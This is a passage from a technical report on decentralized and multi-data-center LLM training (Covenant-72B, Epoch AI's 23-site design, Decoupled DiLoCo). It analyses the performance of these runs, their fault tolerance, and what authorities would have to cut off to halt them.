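Step 4 catches peers who copy. Suppose honest training lowers the loss by 0.010 on the text a peer trained on and by 0.006 on other text. If a second peer submits a copy of the first peer's pseudo-gradient, the loss on the second peer's own text will fall by only about 0.006, because nobody trained on that text. The extra drop of about 0.004 expected from honest training is missing, so the copier's rating falls over several rounds.

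Before averaging the pseudo-gradients, the system also rescales them to a typical size so that no peer can dominate the update by sending very large numbers.

Gauntlet avoids the problem that held up Psyche because the validator only has to check whether a peer's work helps, not reproduce it. But a pseudo-gradient could lower the loss and also teach the model something harmful, which a loss-based test would not detect.

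An average of 24.4 peers submitted work in each round, about seven more than Gauntlet used. Some of the surplus had failed the checks, but when a peer dropped out, one of the others could replace it in the next round. The prospect of payment also attracted new peers. Participation therefore stayed close to the limit for most of the run, even though peers came and went freely.

### How good the model is

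Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models of similar size trained in conventional clusters: Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and K2, from the open research project LLM360. The computing figures below use the usual estimate.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72.7 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
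| FLOP | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 80.9% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.6% | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.0% | 48.0% | 49.4% |

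Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two, with less computing than either. These results tentatively suggest that training over the internet did not reduce performance. The models also differed in their data, tokenizers and training settings, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled.

The differences in data probably favored Covenant-72B. LLaMA-2-70B came out in July 2023 and K2 in 2024. Developers have since learned to select better training text, so a newer model should do better with the same amount of computing. Most of Covenant-72B's training data came from DCLM, a collection of filtered web text that did not exist when Meta trained LLaMA-2.

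Covenant-72B's MMLU score shows how much the choice of data can matter. Before the final annealing phase, the model scored 62.5%, below both older models. Annealing raised the score to 67.1% with only about 14 billion tokens, a little over 1% of the total. More than a quarter of that text was instructions and answers, and the rest included mathematics, code and synthetic web pages. Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU, the best-known test, therefore came from a short phase of training on selected text, which a conventional run could have used just as well.

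After further training as a chatbot, the model again had mixed results. It scored 26.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 19.1% for K2's chatbot and 10.7% for LLaMA-2's. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, it scored 55.0%, compared with 69.8% for K2's chatbot and 63.2% for LLaMA-2's.

A fair test would train the same model on the same data in a cluster. Lidin and colleagues did this only at small scale, where their method improved some of the scores. Their full-scale run, which used strangers' servers and heavily compressed messages, produced a model roughly comparable to conventional ones trained with similar computing. This rules out a severe failure but not a moderate penalty, such as needing 1.5 times the computing.

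The newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a standard model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024, but "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

### What Covenant-72B depended on

Covenant-72B's peers exchanged pseudo-gradients through Cloudflare, an American internet company, rather than connecting to one another directly. Each peer uploaded its pseudo-gradient to its own Cloudflare storage space, and the others downloaded it from there. This made the run simpler, because peers did not have to be online at the same time and the validator could inspect everything before it was used. Cloudflare could have halted the exchanges by closing the accounts, but the peers held full copies of the model, so they could have continued with another storage company after some delay.

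The run also needed the validator to determine which pseudo-gradients to average. Although anyone could supply computing power, Covenant AI steered the run. It prepared the training text and placed it in online storage. When fewer peers took part than planned, it extended the learning rate schedule, and when progress stalled later, it cut the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65.

The run also depended on payments to its peers, which came from Bittensor, a blockchain network that issues a cryptocurrency called TAO. Each peer had to own or rent an expensive server for as long as it took part, so many would probably have left if the payments had stopped, even if their chips still had power.

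A dispute in April 2026, soon after the run, raised the question of who controlled those payments. Covenant AI left Bittensor, and its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of "decentralization theatre". According to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), Dare alleged that Steeves had suspended payments to Covenant AI's subnets and sold tokens to put pressure on the company. Steeves replied that no power to suspend payments existed, and that his token sales were small and had the same effect as anyone else's. He did not respond to the further claim that he effectively controlled the three-person group that approves upgrades to the network.

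It is unclear from the public record who was right. TAO fell 15% on the day of the announcement, and a lower price reduces the value of what participants earn. A run that pays in cryptocurrency can therefore lose machines because of a dispute or a market crash, with no government involved. A government could also try to drive machines away by restricting the exchanges where participants sell their tokens.

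### Larger models and other designs since

Covenant-72B no longer holds the record for model size. In Cruz's *Orion-100B*, the company Macrocosmos reports training a 100-billion-parameter model as a pipeline of 16 stages, with one A100 chip (an Nvidia model from 2020) per machine. The run reached about 65% of the speed of an equivalent set-up in a data center. *Orion-100B* describes the machines as globally distributed, but *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, in TAO Daily, a news site about Bittensor, says they were in five data centers in the United States.

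Cruz describes Orion-100B as an early pretraining run, and it used only 48 chips. The chips ran at about 30% of their theoretical speed, which works out to about 7,500 tokens per second for a model of this size. At that rate, processing as much text as Covenant-72B was trained on would take more than four years. The run supports the idea that a pipeline can handle a model with 100 billion parameters over the internet, but it has not produced a model that can be compared with others.

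Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week* that Chutes, another Bittensor project, demonstrated training on a larger model, with 176 billion parameters, across four machines connected by the internet. This too was a demonstration of the technique and not a full training run.

Covenant AI's former subnet continued under a different design, in which participants did not synchronize their training. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a contest in which each participant downloaded the current best model, trained it independently and submitted the result. If the submitted model had a reliably lower loss than the current best, it became the new best model. The contest ran from June 2 to August 10, 2026, and challengers won 203 of 2,163 comparisons.

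The contest needs very little bandwidth. A 10-billion-parameter model takes up 20 GB at 16 bits per parameter, which a participant can download in 13 minutes at 200 Mbps. But the contest does not combine participants' work. If ten participants each train for a day, the model advances by the best single day of training and the other nine days are wasted, whereas DiLoCo would average all ten results.

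Steeves has said the subnet will train a model with 1 trillion parameters, according to TAO Daily's *teutonic is live*. Training a model that large at 32 bits takes about 16 terabytes of memory, which is what 25 servers with eight H100s each provide. Unless the design changes, every contestant would need a cluster of that size, which would exclude most of the people the network is meant to attract.

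Pluralis-8B remains the clearest test of training on consumer hardware. The run kept its speed over 40 days as machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. It relied on Pluralis's central admission service, the Authorizer, which also checked the software on every machine, although Avraham and colleagues present the system as one that no single entity owns or orchestrates.

Pluralis-8B also lacked a safeguard found in runs with full replicas, such as Covenant-72B, where any peer could have kept a complete copy of the model and continued with whoever was willing. Pluralis intends that no contributor ever hold the whole model, so that contributors can share in its value. The company hosted the saved copies in this run, so only it could easily have reassembled the model. Spreading the model over hundreds of homes made the run harder to stop by cutting off power, but it also made the run more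 dependent on Pluralis and so easier to stop by acting against the company.

### What somebody could have cut off

A single data center could have powered any of these runs. A server with eight B200s can draw about 14 kilowatts, so Covenant-72B's 20 peers would have needed about 300 kilowatts and could have fitted in one room. The runs have shown that training does not require a shared building, but none has yet been large enough that such a building would need its own large power supply.

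Most of the participants were still in data centers, but spread across several. To cut off all the machines, a utility or government would have had to act in many places, often in different countries. The organizers and the services they used were easier targets. Some of these could be replaced, as long as a participant still had a full copy of the model and the organizer was free to set up a substitute.

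| Run | Scale | Machines | What it still depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion parameters, 6 × 10²² FLOP | Up to 14 servers with eight H100s, in up to eight data centers | Prime Intellect, which approved contributors; one master store; Tailscale's private network |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion parameters, about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP when tested | Servers able to hold a full replica | Nous Research, which chose the model and ended the run early; approval of participants; the Solana blockchain |
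| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion parameters, 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Up to 20 servers at a time, with at least eight B200s each | Covenant AI, which steered the run; the validator; Cloudflare's storage; payments through Bittensor |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion parameters, about 3 × 10²² FLOP | 330 volunteer machines over the run, mostly with gaming cards, plus Pluralis's own | Pluralis, which ran the first and last stages, the Authorizer and the saved copies |
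| Teutonic-I (2026) | 10 billion parameters | Contestants' own machines, each training alone | Validators to judge the duels; payments through Bittensor |
| Orion-100B (early run) | 100 billion parameters | 48 single A100s, reportedly in five US data centers | At least one working machine for each of the 16 stages; Macrocosmos's software |

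## Joining several large data centers into one run

The runs over the internet pooled servers owned by different people. A company that owns large clusters also has reason to spread a run, because no single location can supply enough power soon enough. It can afford dedicated fiber-optic cables between its sites. With enough fiber, it can combine gradients after every step, as it would in a single building, and avoid the loss of quality from DiLoCo and compression.

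### Where the power is

Besides slow grid connections, limited transmission capacity makes it hard to power a single large campus. According to Epoch AI, even the largest transmission corridors in the United States carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts (GW) over long distances, so few places could supply a campus of that size without major new lines. Companies can generate their own power, but generating a gigawatt requires infrastructure such as a large gas pipeline. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than a gigawatt of off-grid generation.

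Smaller amounts of power are easier to find. Utilities build for the hours of highest demand, so many plants stand idle for most of the year. The Rock Springs gas plant in Maryland, for example, produces about 2% of what it could. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues (2025) that the US grid could supply 76 GW to new data centers if those centers reduced their computing for about 22 hours a year. But this spare power is scattered over many locations, so a company that wants a lot of it has to build in several.

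*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips across several. The researchers expect power limits to force the next runs to span regions that may be more than 200 kilometers apart. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, November 2026) describes the same pressure across the industry.

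Companies still have good reasons to prefer one campus. Long links can fail, software for several sites is more complicated, and each location has its own permits and regulators. A single campus also lets developers adopt future training methods that need more communication. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to get as much power as they can at each site and to join sites only when they have to.

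### GPT-4.5 and Gemini

OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across multiple clusters. The company's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, explained that the run needed more compute than before and "that compute was not available as part of one cluster", in remarks transcribed in the online notes *GPT 4.5*. This does not establish how far apart the clusters were, and they could have been on the same campus.

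The notes *multicluster training* quote Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, as saying that Google trained the first Gemini models at several sites, with several clusters at each. Each group of 4,096 chips held one replica of the model, and the groups synchronized by ordinary data parallelism.

Google also split the Gemini 2.5 training run across buildings. Epoch AI estimates that the run drew 20 to 200 megawatts (MW) and suspects that it used two to four neighboring buildings. If so, cutting the power to one campus could have stopped it.

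### A 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites

Epoch AI worked out what a much larger and more widely spread run would take. It picked 23 gas plants in the eastern United States, from Illinois to Georgia, each with 307 to 779 MW of spare capacity, for a total of 10 GW. A company would build a data center near each plant and join the centers in a ring with 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The plants stand in for places with spare power, and Epoch AI doubts that these ones would be available.

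The ring has to be fast enough to synchronize the sites without holding up training, so the design starts from the time each step takes:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Chips | 3.7 million, in 51,000 racks |
| Training computing | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days |
| Model | 72 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 4 trillion |
| Training text | 2,000 trillion tokens |
| Batch | 1.1 billion tokens |
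| Updates | 1.8 million |
| Time per update | 4.8 seconds |
| Limit for synchronization | 0.25 seconds |

The run would be about 100 times the size of Grok 4's, the largest when Epoch AI wrote. The limit of 0.25 seconds means synchronization adds at most about 5%, or 5 days, to the training time.

Every site holds a full replica of the model and processes a share of each batch in proportion to its computing power. The sites then combine their gradients using ring all-reduce. Each site divides its gradient into 23 parts. Partial sums of each part travel along the ring in both directions, and every site they pass adds its own numbers. When a sum is complete, it travels on until all the sites have it. This takes about as long as one trip around the ring, plus the time to send one full gradient over each link.

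The gradient has 16 bits for each of the 72 trillion parameters, or about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). Links of 6 petabits per second (Pbps) can send it in 190 milliseconds. Light in fiber takes another 24 milliseconds to cover 4,800 kilometers, and delays in the switches are negligible. The total is about 220 milliseconds, just under the limit.

A 6 Pbps link has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the fiber would cost $290 million to lay and the switches would cost $120 million. The data centers would cost about $90 billion to build and the racks another $150 billion, so the network accounts for less than 0.2% of the total.

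That figure is probably too low, because Epoch AI does not list the transceivers that turn electrical signals into light and back. At 800 Gbps per channel, each link needs 7,500 channels, so 23 links need about 345,000 transceivers, with one at each end of every channel. If each cost $10,000, they would add about $3.5 billion. The network would then cost several times what Epoch AI estimates, but still under 2% of the total.

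### Why ordinary data parallelism is enough

The design works because money can buy more bandwidth, and the remaining delay is short compared with a training step. On a 10 Gbps business internet connection, the same method could synchronize a model of only about 560 million parameters in a second. Dedicated fiber raises the bandwidth 600,000-fold. The signal still takes 24 milliseconds to go around the ring, but the chips spend 4.8 seconds on each batch.

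The result depends heavily on that batch size. Beyond a certain point, a larger batch hardly improves the gradient, so a developer cannot keep lengthening the steps by enlarging the batch. Epoch AI gets 1.1 billion tokens by extrapolating from research in which the useful batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training text. DeepSeek-V3's batches were only 63 million tokens. If that were also the limit here, the run would need about 32 million updates, and each could take only 0.27 seconds. Synchronization would then nearly double the training time, unless the sites did most of it while computing. More fiber would help, but the 24-millisecond delay alone would be 9% of each step.

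A company has little reason to accept DiLoCo's side effects if data parallelism is fast enough. Li and colleagues considered only methods that leave training results unchanged, because other methods would make it harder for Meta's model developers to tune and debug their runs.

### The test between Chicago and Virginia

Nvidia has measured how distance affects training on real hardware. It first ran training of Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 chips in one data center in Chicago. It then used the same number of chips with half of them in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away. A signal took 21 milliseconds to travel there and back.

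Nvidia reduced the traffic between the cities by synchronizing in three stages:

1. The chips within each data center add up their gradients, so that each chip ends up with the local total for a different part of the model.
2. Each chip exchanges its part with a counterpart in the other city, and they add the two totals.
3. The chips in each data center share the results with one another.

Each data center has to send only one combined gradient over the long link, however many replicas it holds. The software also divides the gradient into chunks and sends some while the chips are still computing others.

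The two data centers together processed over 96% as much text per second as the single one. The chips ran at 49% of their theoretical speed, compared with 51% in Chicago alone. This is strong evidence that placing data centers 1,000 kilometers apart need not slow training much. However, the test used only two sites and fewer than a thousandth of the chips in Epoch AI's design. Nvidia also does not report the link's bandwidth, so the result does not show how much fiber such a run needs.

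### Lost data and many experts

Long links slow training more when they lose data. In Meta's network, connections between regions lose packets (the small units in which networks send data) more than 20 times as often as connections within a building. Li and colleagues simulated the effect on a run that used data parallelism between buildings. When they raised the delay from 50 microseconds to 1 millisecond (the delay over about 200 kilometers of fiber), each step took 7% longer on a network that lost no packets and 30% longer on a network that lost one in 5,000.

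Epoch AI assumes much less delay from resending data, with about one resend per synchronization, which adds 1 millisecond. The estimates differ partly because the sender in Meta's simulation repeats everything from the lost packet onward, whereas Epoch AI assumes that it repeats only what was damaged. Epoch AI also counts only transmission errors, although busy switches can drop packets too. Li and colleagues suggest sending some extra data in advance so that the receiver can fill the gaps itself.

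Each token in a mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of the experts, but data-parallel replicas have to synchronize all of them, so adding experts increases the traffic without increasing the computing per token. A pipeline between the sites avoids this because it sends only the intermediate results for each token. Li and colleagues compared the two arrangements over links with a sixteenth of the capacity the chips could use. The pipeline was 49% faster for a model with 128 experts, on 128 chips in two clusters. Data parallelism was 28% faster for a model without experts, on a separate cluster of 64 chips.

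Epoch AI's hypothetical model is a mixture of experts, so the design needs 6 Pbps. A company with less fiber might prefer a pipeline, with different layers of the model at each site, but the run would need a spare copy of each site's layers elsewhere to survive a cutoff.

Reinforcement learning needs far less bandwidth between data centers. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a system that updates a model in one data center and uses spare chips in a second to generate attempts at problems. One machine in the second data center downloads the new parameters over the slow link and passes them to the other machines there. Each step took 60 seconds, compared with 68 when every machine downloaded its own copy.

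### The networks companies have built

By late 2026, companies had built networks for such runs. Microsoft has joined its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are about 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft did this because large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility, according to its *Infinite scale* (2025). Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the company laid some of the cables for this network and repurposed others it had bought years earlier. The network carries only AI work, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*, and TechInformed lists OpenAI among its users.

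In 2025, Microsoft said this network could carry up to 400 terabits per second, a fifteenth of what Epoch AI's design needs on each link. That is plenty for today's models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, with 2 trillion parameters, has a gradient of 32 terabits at 16 bits per parameter. Two sites could send the gradient in 0.08 seconds if the full capacity were available between them.

Meta has much faster links over shorter distances. Its Prometheus cluster in Ohio will have 1 GW of capacity and span several buildings in one region, according to Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026). Techstrong.it reports that the network behind it reaches 16 to 48 Pbps between each pair of regions, well above Epoch AI's 6 Pbps. Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* reports that Meta also plans to train across regions hundreds of kilometers apart.

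Google DeepMind has studied a cheaper approach, training a model across four regions with its newer version of DiLoCo, which can use the ordinary links between data centers. Miller (2026), in *Google Explores Distributed AI Training*, expects this approach to supplement the largest clusters with idle chips, not replace them.

DiLoCo could also join sites much farther apart. Suppose a company trained a 32-billion-parameter model at sites on two continents, with a 25 Gbps link between them. One gradient, at 16 bits per parameter, would take about 20 seconds to send. Synchronizing after every step would leave the chips idle for much of the time, unless the steps were very long. With 4-bit messages every 100 steps, as in Streaming DiLoCo, each exchange would take about 5 seconds, and the chips could easily keep training during it. The company would not need petabits of fiber capacity, and its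 sites could be in different countries.

### What a cutoff would have to reach

Spreading a run over several large data centers makes it much less dependent on any one. In Epoch AI's design, the largest site has 8% of the total power. If the run could continue without it, training on the other 22 sites would take about 108 days instead of 100. An authority would have to close the nine largest sites to remove half the power.

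But the 23 sites are not all independent. The coordinates in Epoch AI's list put two of them a few hundred meters apart in Monroe, Georgia, and another two about a kilometer apart in Sayreville, New Jersey. Data centers that close could easily share a substation or a transmission line. The two at Sayreville would together have 895 MW, more than the largest single site.

The sites would not be hard to find either, since the smallest would draw over a third as much power as San Diego. All 23 are in one country and would train for one company, so a single order could still cover them all. Companies have little reason to use much smaller sites. Epoch AI sees hardly any benefit in spreading a run over a thousand or more sites, "except perhaps for concealing them".

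A grid operator would find it harder than a government to stop such a run. Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta get their power from different utilities, and neither utility can switch off both. Meta's Ohio cluster includes leased sites and its own gas generators, according to SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence*, so disconnecting it from the grid might not shut it down completely. But some runs across data centers depend on one grid. A paper on stabilizing the power use of training jobs, which *multicluster training* quotes and attributes to OpenAI, describes jobs that fill several data centers "in the same grid".

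Joining sites makes the run depend on the fiber between them. Nobody can guard 4,800 kilometers of cable along highways, and ordinary internet connections would be far slower. If the sites form a ring, one break still leaves a path between every pair, although the sites would have to synchronize differently. Two breaks split them into two groups that can no longer exchange gradients.

Each group would still have power, chips and full replicas of the model, so it could train alone while crews repaired the cable. The groups could also switch to DiLoCo. With 4-bit messages every 100 steps, a 72-trillion-parameter model would need an average of about 600 Gbps between them, a ten-thousandth of the original bandwidth. A large company could rent that much. DiLoCo would treat the two groups as two replicas. Charles and colleagues found no penalty with two replicas for models of a few billion parameters,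 but nobody has tested DiLoCo on a model nearly this large. The company would need to have the software ready before the cable was cut.

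## What happens when a site is lost during training

If a cable cut splits a training run in two, each half can continue only if its software can work without the other half. Conventional training software cannot, because it runs all the chips as one machine. If one building loses power, the chips in every other building stop too. A single broken chip has the same effect, which is why most research on surviving the loss of a site began as research on hardware faults.

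### Why one failure stops the whole run

Each step needs results from every chip, so one failed chip holds up the rest. The other chips cannot continue without it, because standard communication software fixes the list of participants at the start. All of them have to restart from the last checkpoint and repeat any work done since it was saved. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters, the optimizer state and the run's position in the training data.

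If failures come at random, each one erases, on average, half the work done between two checkpoints. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a run on 504 chips that at one stage saved a checkpoint every 2.2 hours. The run lost an average of 0.98 hours of work in each of its 23 interruptions. Saving more often would reduce the loss, but according to *FFTrainer* (2025), checkpoints of large models are too big to write within one training step, and frequent saving slows training.

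Restarting takes longer as the number of chips grows, because every chip has to reconnect. *FFTrainer* cites a case in which this took up to 1,000 seconds for 2,048 chips. Meta rewrote its communication software and cut the time to 17 seconds for 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds for 98,000 (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*). Finding a replacement machine, loading the checkpoint and running the first training step, which is slow, bring the total to as much as 10 minutes.

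Training runs on more chips also have more frequent failures. A Meta job on 32,000 chips lost only 3–5% of its time. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 chips. If each failure stops training for 10 minutes, the chips do useful work for 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44% of the time.

Even that is optimistic, because it leaves out the work repeated after each failure. Meta normally saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, which takes about 33 minutes, so a run that failed every 18 minutes would usually fail before reaching the next one. *PHOENIX* (2026) uses Meta's figures to argue for swapping in a spare machine without restarting the job or repeating any steps.

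### Carrying on with fewer machines

Google measures these losses using goodput, the share of allotted machine time spent on useful training. It concluded that checkpoints in storage would not be enough for the largest of its first Gemini models, so it recovered from failures using copies of the model in the memory of healthy machines. Goodput rose from 85% to 97%, according to *Gemini* (2023).

Google's next improvement was elasticity, which lets training continue when a chip fails. The software drops the failed chip's "slice", a fixed group of chips, and continues with the other slices. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that each interruption then lasts tens of seconds, compared with 10 minutes or more when training had to wait for healthy machines. Training runs at about 97% of full speed while the slice recovers. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports 93%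 goodput for the whole run.

Meta's version treats a whole replica as the unit that can fail. At the start of each step, the replicas compare step numbers, and any that have fallen behind copy the current state from a healthy replica's memory while the healthy ones compute. A returning replica contributes a gradient of zero for that step. Because it has copied the others' parameters and applies the same combined gradient, it finishes the step identical to them.

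Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 98,000 H100s, divided into 12 replicas in four buildings. When they killed one replica of 8,192 chips, all training stalled for about three minutes, and then the other 11 replicas continued at their usual speed per chip. Training stalled for another 100 seconds when the lost replica came back. The team traced 90 seconds of the combined stall to two avoidable delays, without which it would last about three minutes. At one failure every 18 minutes, the chips would then do useful work 80% of the time, compared with about 71% with the stalls as measured.

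This is the closest thing to a real cutoff at full scale, since thousands of chips disappeared at once and training continued. If the replicas were spread evenly, cutting the power to one building would have removed three of them. The team shut down three replicas at a time in much smaller tests on 256 chips. It did this twice in 11,000 steps, for 4,000 steps each time. The loss fluctuated but ended where it would have without the failures.

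Both companies' systems still combine gradients at every step, so they need fast links between sites, and every failure briefly stops all the chips.

### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, removes the shared pause, so replicas never wait for one another. It builds on Streaming DiLoCo, in which replicas exchange one fragment of the model at a time but still have to keep in step. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a central program called the synchronizer holds the shared version of the model and updates it with whatever arrives from the replicas.

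*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* divides the model into 24 fragments. One is due at every step, so each fragment comes up every 24 steps:

1. Each replica trains on its own share of the data. After every step, it reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. When a fragment is due, the synchronizer waits until a minimum number of replicas have reported. In most of the tests, the minimum was one.
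3. It then waits a little longer, for a "grace window", so that slower replicas can take part.
4. It collects the fragment from every replica that has reported and computes a weighted average of their changes.
5. It applies the outer update, with momentum, and sends out the new fragment.
6. Each replica overwrites its own version of the fragment and keeps training.

A replica that has failed gets a weight of zero, and the others carry on as before.

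The grace window uses time that would otherwise go to waste. A replica expects its new fragment two training steps after sending the old one, so the spare time is

slack = 2 × step time − (time to reach the minimum + time to synchronize).

The slack is 5 seconds if each step takes 5 seconds, the first report arrives after 1 second, and synchronizing takes 4 seconds. The synchronizer can wait for most of that time without delaying any site.

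The grace window strongly affects model quality. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on eight replicas using two generations of chips. The slowest replica trailed the fastest by 18%, and the team added random differences in speed. When the synchronizer waited for all eight replicas, the model averaged 54.4 on text tests and 37.6 on image tests, but goodput was only 84%. When it waited for one, goodput rose to 100%, but the scores fell to 51.4 and 25.7. With the grace window, goodput stayed at 100% and the scores recovered to 55.3 and 37.0.

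The weights keep slow or damaged replicas from counting too much:

weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

Suppose a healthy replica processes 24 million tokens in 24 steps. With tokens counted in millions, its weight is its total tokens times its tokens per step, or 24 × 1 = 24. A replica that has lost half its chips might process 12 million tokens in the same 24 steps, for a weight of 12 × 0.5 = 6. It processed half as many tokens but gets a quarter of the weight, because its gradients came from smaller batches and were noisier.

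After a short interruption, a replica resumes from its old parameters, and the regular updates replace them all within 24 steps. A new replica, or one that has been away longer, waits for one fragment from the synchronizer and records the fragment's time stamp. It then requests a copy of the parameters and optimizer state from that moment from a healthy replica. It stores incoming updates until the copy arrives, then applies them in sequence to catch up.

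The copy contains three numbers per parameter. If each number is 32 bits, the copy for a 5-billion-parameter model would take 8 minutes to send over a 1 Gbps link. An elastic run using ordinary data parallelism would have to wait the full 8 minutes. Decoupled DiLoCo allows up to 24 steps for the transfer, so with 20-second steps the other replicas would not have to wait.

### A failure every 26 seconds

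To test the system at a scale nobody has built, the team simulated hardware failures. If chips fail independently, the average time between failures in a run is the average time between failures of one chip, divided by the number of chips. The team assumed that each chip fails once a year, which is 31.5 million seconds. With 1.2 million chips, a failure comes every

31,536,000 / 1,200,000 ≈ 26 seconds.

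In the simulation, a failed chip takes its slice out of the run, and the slice returns after a random delay. Each resizing takes tens of seconds, but only the replica that contains the slice has to stop for it. The results show what share of the machines' time went to useful training:

| System | 150,000 chips | 300,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, not elastic | 72% | 57% | 27% | 18% |
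| Conventional, elastic | 88% | 80% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled, 2 replicas | 94% | 88% | 70% | 54% |
| Decoupled, 8 replicas | 98% | 96% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled, 16 replicas | 99% | 98% | 93% | 86% |

Eight replicas with a total of 1.2 million chips match one elastic system with 150,000 chips, because each replica has 150,000 chips and is affected only by its own failures.

Google DeepMind's paper compares the 88% for eight replicas with 58% for elastic training. The company's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), compares it with 27%, the figure without elasticity. The 27% baseline is fair for a developer whose software restarts after every failure, but Google already had elastic training. About half of the 61-point difference between 27% and 88% comes from elasticity and half from decoupling the replicas.

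The assumed failure rate is also pessimistic, as the team acknowledges. Meta's estimate of one failure every 18 minutes among 100,000 chips works out to one per chip every 3.4 years, and the 504-chip run had a similar rate. At Meta's rate, a run with 1.2 million chips would have a failure about every 90 seconds, and its results would be close to those in the 300,000 column, where decoupling raises goodput from 80% to 96%. The results in the 1.2 million column would apply to a run with about 4 million chips, slightly more than in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design.

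### Which results are real

The goodput figures and the most striking bandwidth figure come entirely from simulation. In the bandwidth simulation, Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.84 Gbps and conventional training needs 198, for a 5-billion-parameter model at eight data centers with one-second steps, 4-bit messages and chips that spend 95% of their time computing. With 16-bit messages, Decoupled DiLoCo would need 3.3 Gbps. With five-second steps and 4-bit messages, it would need 0.17 Gbps, compared with 40 for conventional training.

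The test scores come from models the team actually trained, on thousands of chips at most. For some of them, the team simulated the failures of a much larger system by generating a list of failures, then removing and restoring parts of the run to match. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text tests, both without failures and with the simulated failures of a 1.2-million-chip system. The elastic model scored 70.1 without failures and 69.7 with them.

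In separate runs without failures, models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters scored within a point of conventionally trained models on text tests. On image tests, they scored 0.6 to 2.1 points lower across all three sizes. That gap may close with longer training, since a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 1.3 trillion tokens scored 1.5 points higher than its conventional counterpart.

The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2–5 Gbps. Two of the eight replicas were in the South, three in the West, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. The model trained at about the same speed as with all eight in one data center. Douillard reports that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization over the same links. The paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a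 conventional run would reserve more bandwidth.

The 12-billion-parameter run is good evidence that the method works over long distances and ordinary links, but it tested speed, not what happens when a region goes offline. In July 2026, Miller still described Decoupled DiLoCo as research.

### From broken chips to a deliberate cutoff

With a minimum of one replica, the synchronizer can in principle keep going until a single site is left. What a cutoff takes away is speed. Suppose a company plans a 100-day run at eight equal sites, and an authority closes some of them on day 50. To do the same total amount of computing, the remaining sites need longer than the planned 50 days:

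| Sites lost | Capacity left | Days still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7/8 | 57 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 67 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 100 |
| 7 | 1/8 | 400 |

Losing one site is a minor problem. Losing four halves the pace, and a company might rent chips elsewhere to make up the difference. If seven are lost, the run can continue but is probably not worth finishing.

Closing a site destroys only a few minutes of that site's training, because the synchronizer has a copy of each fragment that is at most about 24 steps old.

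The goodput results are weaker evidence about such a cutoff than they seem, because random failures rarely take down many sites at once. If each of eight sites were independently down 10% of the time, four or more would be down together only about 0.5% of the time. A government can order four sites to close at once, however reliable their hardware is. The simulated chips also came back after failing. After a permanent closure, the replica's share of the training data goes unused unless the company has another copy and assigns it elsewhere.

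One of the team's experiments comes closer. To test whether a run could use idle chips, the team trained a 2-billion-parameter model with four permanent replicas and up to twelve more that came and went, as they might if more chips were free at night. The run repeatedly lost three-quarters of its capacity. The model's final loss was at most 0.23% higher than with four replicas throughout. As in the original DiLoCo run that halved its replicas midway, the model was small and the departures were planned, but the results suggest that a sudden drop in replicas does not in itself ruin training.

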